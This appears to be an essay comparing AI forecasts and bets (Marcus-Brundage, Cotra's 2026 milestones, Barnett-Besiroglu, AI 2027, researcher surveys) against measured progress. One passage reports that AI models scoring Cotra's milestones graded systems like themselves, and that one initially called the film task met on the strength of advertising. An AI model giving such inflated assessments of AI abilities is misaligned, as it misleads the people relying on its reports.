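| December 2024 | Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks, none of them physical, with some tailoring allowed |
| 2026 | Jensen Huang of Nvidia | An agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars |
| 2026 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer, with uneven ability |
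| 2026 | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments |
| November 2026 | Mollick | Matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer |

Marcus has raised the number of successes he asks for. Four of his five tasks from 2022, those on films, novels, code and proofs, are also in the bet with Brundage. If a single system did all four, Marcus would lose on the terms he offered Musk, but Brundage would have only four of the eight successes he needs. The requirement for a single system also came two years after the original offer.

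The prize-level tasks, which Marcus first wrote to rebut Musk, contributed most to this change, since general intelligence hardly requires a Pulitzer.

The tasks have changed much less. The code task still requires more than 10,000 lines, the proof task became easier, the cooking task was dropped, and Brundage accepted all the terms. Marcus's main concern has not changed. His 2022 article, reprinted as *Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI*, already called for AI that was "genuinely trustworthy". Marcus says that in 2001 he anticipated hallucinations in large neural networks, and that in 2016 he warned that unusual situations would be a serious problem for driverless cars. The bet's original text covers both shortcomings he named in September 2026, invention and the lack of prize-worthy novels.

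The definition in the *Nature* reply, by contrast, has no pass mark, so an optimist cannot know what evidence would meet it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are probably right that it is closer to the original meaning of AGI than a benchmark score is. But a critic who relies on it can always find another environment where AI is still unproven, a freedom Marcus gave up when he made the bet.

Among the optimists, Huang has loosened the standard most. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he considers AGI achieved because an agent could make an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars. A single lucky success would meet that definition. His claim is limited, since he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%.

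Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, though he accepted that its abilities would still be uneven. His definition and Mollick's both leave out physical work, which Marcus's 2022 list included. Leaving it out makes AGI easier to reach, though Marcus made the same concession when he and Brundage dropped the cooking task.

Musk's wording is almost as strict as it was in 2024, but his deadline has moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027.

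Most of these changes don't affect the bet, because the two men fixed its tasks, pass mark and deadline in December 2024. But they left *N*, the number of extra pages that a paper in the proof test may depend on, to be announced. Both now have a much better idea of how well AI can formalise mathematics than when they agreed to the test, so whatever number they choose, one of them could reasonably complain that the other chose it with the results in mind.

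## How well have dated milestones predicted the pace of AI?

In 1957 Simon and Newell expected AI to advance faster than it did. Forecasters of the past few years have more often underestimated its pace, and AI has passed many of their technical milestones early, especially in mathematics. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are among the most useful, because she gave each one a probability and scored them in public.

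### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In mid-January 2026, Cotra listed ten tasks on the blog Planned Obsolescence, an easier and a harder one in each of five fields. She gave each easier task about an 80% chance of being within AI's ability by the end of the year, and each harder task about a 20% chance, so she expected AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She posted an update on the tasks there on 13 August, with more than four months left.

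| Field | Task at about 80% | August | Task at about 20% | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
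| Video | Make a four-minute film with two characters and a fairly coherent plot from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that she could not easily tell from a festival entry | Not met |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that people buy on Steam, an online games shop | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as or better than two games she admires | Clearly not met |
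| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish | Met "in spirit" |

Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, so that forecast was easy to score. The birthday party forecast was much harder to score. AI seemed able to do each part of the job, but Cotra knew of no public example of a system doing all of it. She called the result unclear because a system might succeed only with more preparation and computing than anyone would put into a child's party. The judges of the Marcus-Brundage bet could face the same problem with tasks nobody has tried.

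Cotra's forecast about a mathematics paper was ambiguous for a different reason. By August, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the forecast. OpenAI's October release of 722 papers makes the forecast look more clearly met, although solving a problem and writing it up to a journal's standard are different skills.

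Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. They could search for obscure examples faster than she could, but they were also grading the abilities of systems like themselves. Their verdicts differed on the party milestone, where Fable's answer was that somebody had probably already organised one with AI. Fable also initially scored the four-minute film as met because several start-ups advertise such a product, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

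Overall, she felt that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. On that estimate, the seven months from mid-January to mid-August brought as much progress as she had expected in nine to ten and a half months. The estimate is her impression across fields, not a calculation from the ten results. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, games and game design were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track.

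Cotra warned that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A list of such tasks therefore tends to exaggerate how fast AI is improving at everything else. Partly for this reason, she did not automatically raise her 10% estimate that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026.

### What ten results can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Cotra's ten forecasts are far too few to measure this. Suppose her five easier tasks are independent, and compare a world where each really has an 80% chance with one where each has only a 60% chance:

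| Easier tasks met | If the true chance is 80% | If the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 8% |
| 4 | 41% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 35% |
| 2 or fewer | 6% | 32% |

Cotra expected AI to meet four milestones. If it meets exactly four, that result is only 1.6 times as likely if she is well calibrated as if she is badly overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer successes about a quarter of the time.

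The tasks are not independent either, because one better model would help with most of them. In an extreme case, all the results might depend on the general pace of AI. Say there is a 20% chance of a slow year, in which AI does none of the ten tasks, a 60% chance of an ordinary year, in which it does the five easier ones, and a 20% chance of a fast year, in which it does all ten. Each easier task then has an 80% chance and each harder one a 20% chance, as Cotra forecast. But there would be a 40% chance of a total of zero or ten, which would make her record look bad even though every probability was right.

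The real tasks are less closely linked than that, since AI advanced quickly in mathematics while Cotra knew of no wedding it had planned. Still, ten forecasts about one technology in one year contain much less information than ten forecasts about unrelated events. The two video tasks overlap so much that Cotra thought she had set them too close together.

A simple count also leaves out timing. If AI has completed all five easier tasks and the mathematics paper by the end of 2026, the total will be six, against an expected five. The forecast would look excellent, but that total would also be compatible with her view that progress was 30% to 50% faster than she predicted.

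### A forecast that failed in weeks

In January Cotra also forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Time horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year. At that rate the record would reach just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she added a little in case the recent faster trend continued.

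By early March she thought the forecast was much too low, as she explained on Planned Obsolescence (2026). METR had put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By February, AI had gone through more than half of the doublings she expected for the whole year.

The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra was more impressed by the individual results. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by December.

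That new guess may be impossible to check, because both it and the old forecast exceed the 16 hours that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Cotra, who now works at METR, also doubts that time horizons will make sense for very long projects. Ten people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a year-long software project into jobs of a few weeks. An AI that reliably does 80-hour jobs might therefore make steady progress on projects of any size.

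The previous year, Cotra had erred in the other direction. In December 2024 she was one of 421 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025 for a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends. By her own account, she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue. She still came third, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which gives the medians:

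| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
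| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Yet their forecasts were close on mathematics, too high on bug-fixing, and almost half too low on revenue. Lowering benchmark forecasts for 2026 because of the 2025 results would have been the wrong correction.

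### The Barnett-Besiroglu bet

A much earlier bet failed because Barnett and Besiroglu had not looked closely at the milestones they wrote. In April 2022, they offered even odds in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* that at most one of seven milestones would be met before 2026. They were responding to a forum post urging leaders of the effective altruism movement to prepare for dangerously powerful AI within three to seven years.

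Barnett later went through the list and explained what he had got wrong:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | Scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years |
| A training run using 10<sup>30</sup> operations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend in computing would have been enough |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
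| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold was probably easier than he had been told |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | He still thought he was right |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles in a self-driving Tesla | The distance was shorter than he had realised |

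A low score can be misleading, as it was on MATH. When Barnett made the bet, the best published result was 6.9%, and he had relied on other people's descriptions of the benchmark as very hard. He then downloaded the problems and found that ordinary calculation software could solve many of them. The 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, so the score was low mostly because nobody had tried a good one. On Manifold, he described his mistake as expecting AGI too late and failing to notice that he would lose unless existing trends slowed down.

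Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the deadline. Barnett did not think he had technically lost yet. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% on each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. His concession is good evidence that he had changed his mind, but weaker evidence of which milestones AI had met. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025. By about then, readers reviewing the list thought AI had met the benchmark and mathematics milestones but not the dishwashing and driving ones.

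People who write their own milestones can usually tilt them in their favour, though Barnett and Besiroglu wrote the whole list and still lost. The odds can also tilt a bet. They also offered a version with a 2030 deadline, in which they risked $500 to win $1,500 and so needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose, so the offer was not a claim that AI would be slow.

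Only two people took the bets, although many on the forum expected AGI soon. This is weak evidence that the others didn't believe their own forecasts, since someone who expects a catastrophe has little use for money afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem in a bet about the end of the world. He paid his opponent, the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the start, and Yudkowsky must repay him with winnings if the world still exists in 2030.

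Caplan has also bet against Barnett on AI exam grades. After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm that March. One A did not settle the bet, but it showed that an AI might meet the terms well before the deadline.

### AI 2027 and its pace

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating all coding early in 2027 and far surpassing people by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was happening at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a change expected to take 13 months took about 20.

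The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But by mid-2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 72% to 74.5%, short of the predicted 85%.

The overall figure depends on how one combines the 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project thought this gave computing too much weight, so it averaged within categories first and got between 58% and 66%. That choice is sensible, and it made the project's own scenario look less accurate. Progress on coding time horizons was slightly ahead of the project's model but only 66% of the pace on its published graph, because the graph contained an error.

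At 65% of the original pace, the rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. Later estimates were faster, so the pace measured in one year is evidently a weak guide to the next. In October, Todd (2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90% in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project (2026) said in the title of an update that the climb would probably happen in 2027 "after all".

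### What surveys of AI researchers expected

The largest record comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Almost all the questions stayed the same, so the answers can be compared over time, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In October 2023, 2,778 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that this date was 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey, which took place before ChatGPT came out.

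Respondents to the 2016 survey predicted that AI would probably be able to write a bestselling book by 2049. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI at least an even chance of making, by 2028, a song that people could not tell from a popular musician's new release. No AI system is known to have written a bestseller alone, so 2049 could still be right, although the quality of AI's short fiction makes it look much too late. AI has progressed faster with songs, and in November 2025 an AI-generated country song topped one of Billboard's charts for paid downloads, though this took only a few thousand sales. Reaching these milestones depends on marketing, fame and public taste as well as talent.

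The worst miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Clay institute's million-dollar problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes solution in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had expected something like this, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

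Small changes in wording can affect forecasts as much as new evidence. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for when every occupation could be fully automated. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Their median is still informative about expert opinion, but it is not a precise forecast.

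Even short-range forecasts have gone out of date almost immediately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) both gave median forecasts of about three and a half hours for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The survey opened on 20 April, when the record was an hour and a half. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos to its chart on 8 May, before the survey closed, and Todd says that AI had already reached three hours in April. Many respondents were probably predicting a time horizon for December that was about to appear on METR's chart.

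### Who chooses which forecasts to grade

State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It makes about ten falsifiable predictions a year and grades all of them, so it cannot quietly drop its failures. But its 48% hit rate is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were, because 48% would be poor for safe predictions but impressive for surprising ones.

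The selection is more obvious in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site that tracks the "loudest" predictions about AI. By September it had counted one in five as hits. Loud predictions are often extreme, so this is a fair sample of hype but not of forecasting in general. Todd scored a different set, mostly benchmarks and revenue, and concluded that almost everyone had been too cautious except the heads of AI companies, whose predictions were usually only a little early.

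The subject of each forecast in the Ledger may explain its result better than who made it. The only hit was the Olympiad gold medal, which a system could win by itself. Three of the four misses depended on what people did with AI: hospitals doing without radiologists, developers letting AI write 90% of their code, and companies taking on AI agents as workers. An ability can arrive years before most people use it, because they first have to trust it, pay for it and reorganise their work around it.

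In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a conference talk from July, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The evidence so far supports him, although AI use has sometimes grown faster than forecast. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to Todd, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected. Revenue also beat nearly all predictions. Forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, though they were badly wrong about mathematics.

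The distinction also changed what Barnett concluded from his lost bet. His median date for AI that scores very highly on university exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, still more than twenty years after the exam date.

### Forecasts on the Marcus-Brundage bet

In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but they were not pessimistic about AI in general. On related questions, they gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance of translating arbitrary proofs into a checkable form. In September 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 28% chance that any AI would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year, according to the listing *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*.

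The 83% figure is nearly two years old, and it came weeks after AI researchers had predicted a solution to a major open mathematics problem around 2054. Anyone who shared their view would have given Brundage almost no chance on the discovery task. This matters because he cannot win without at least one prize-level success.

Suppose for simplicity that AI is certain to do the other seven tasks, and that each prize-level task has an independent 5% chance. Brundage then wins 14% of the time, close to the chance Metaculus gave him. If the chance that the judges accept AI's mathematics as Nobel-level discovery rises to 60%, and nothing else changes, he wins 64% of the time. If AI also has only a 50% chance of doing all seven other tasks, his chance falls to about 32%, plus a little for the cases where AI misses one or two of the seven but does more of the prize-level tasks. So the current odds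 depend heavily on how the judges read "paradigm-shifting" and "bug-free", which no one can predict from a record of AI's progress.
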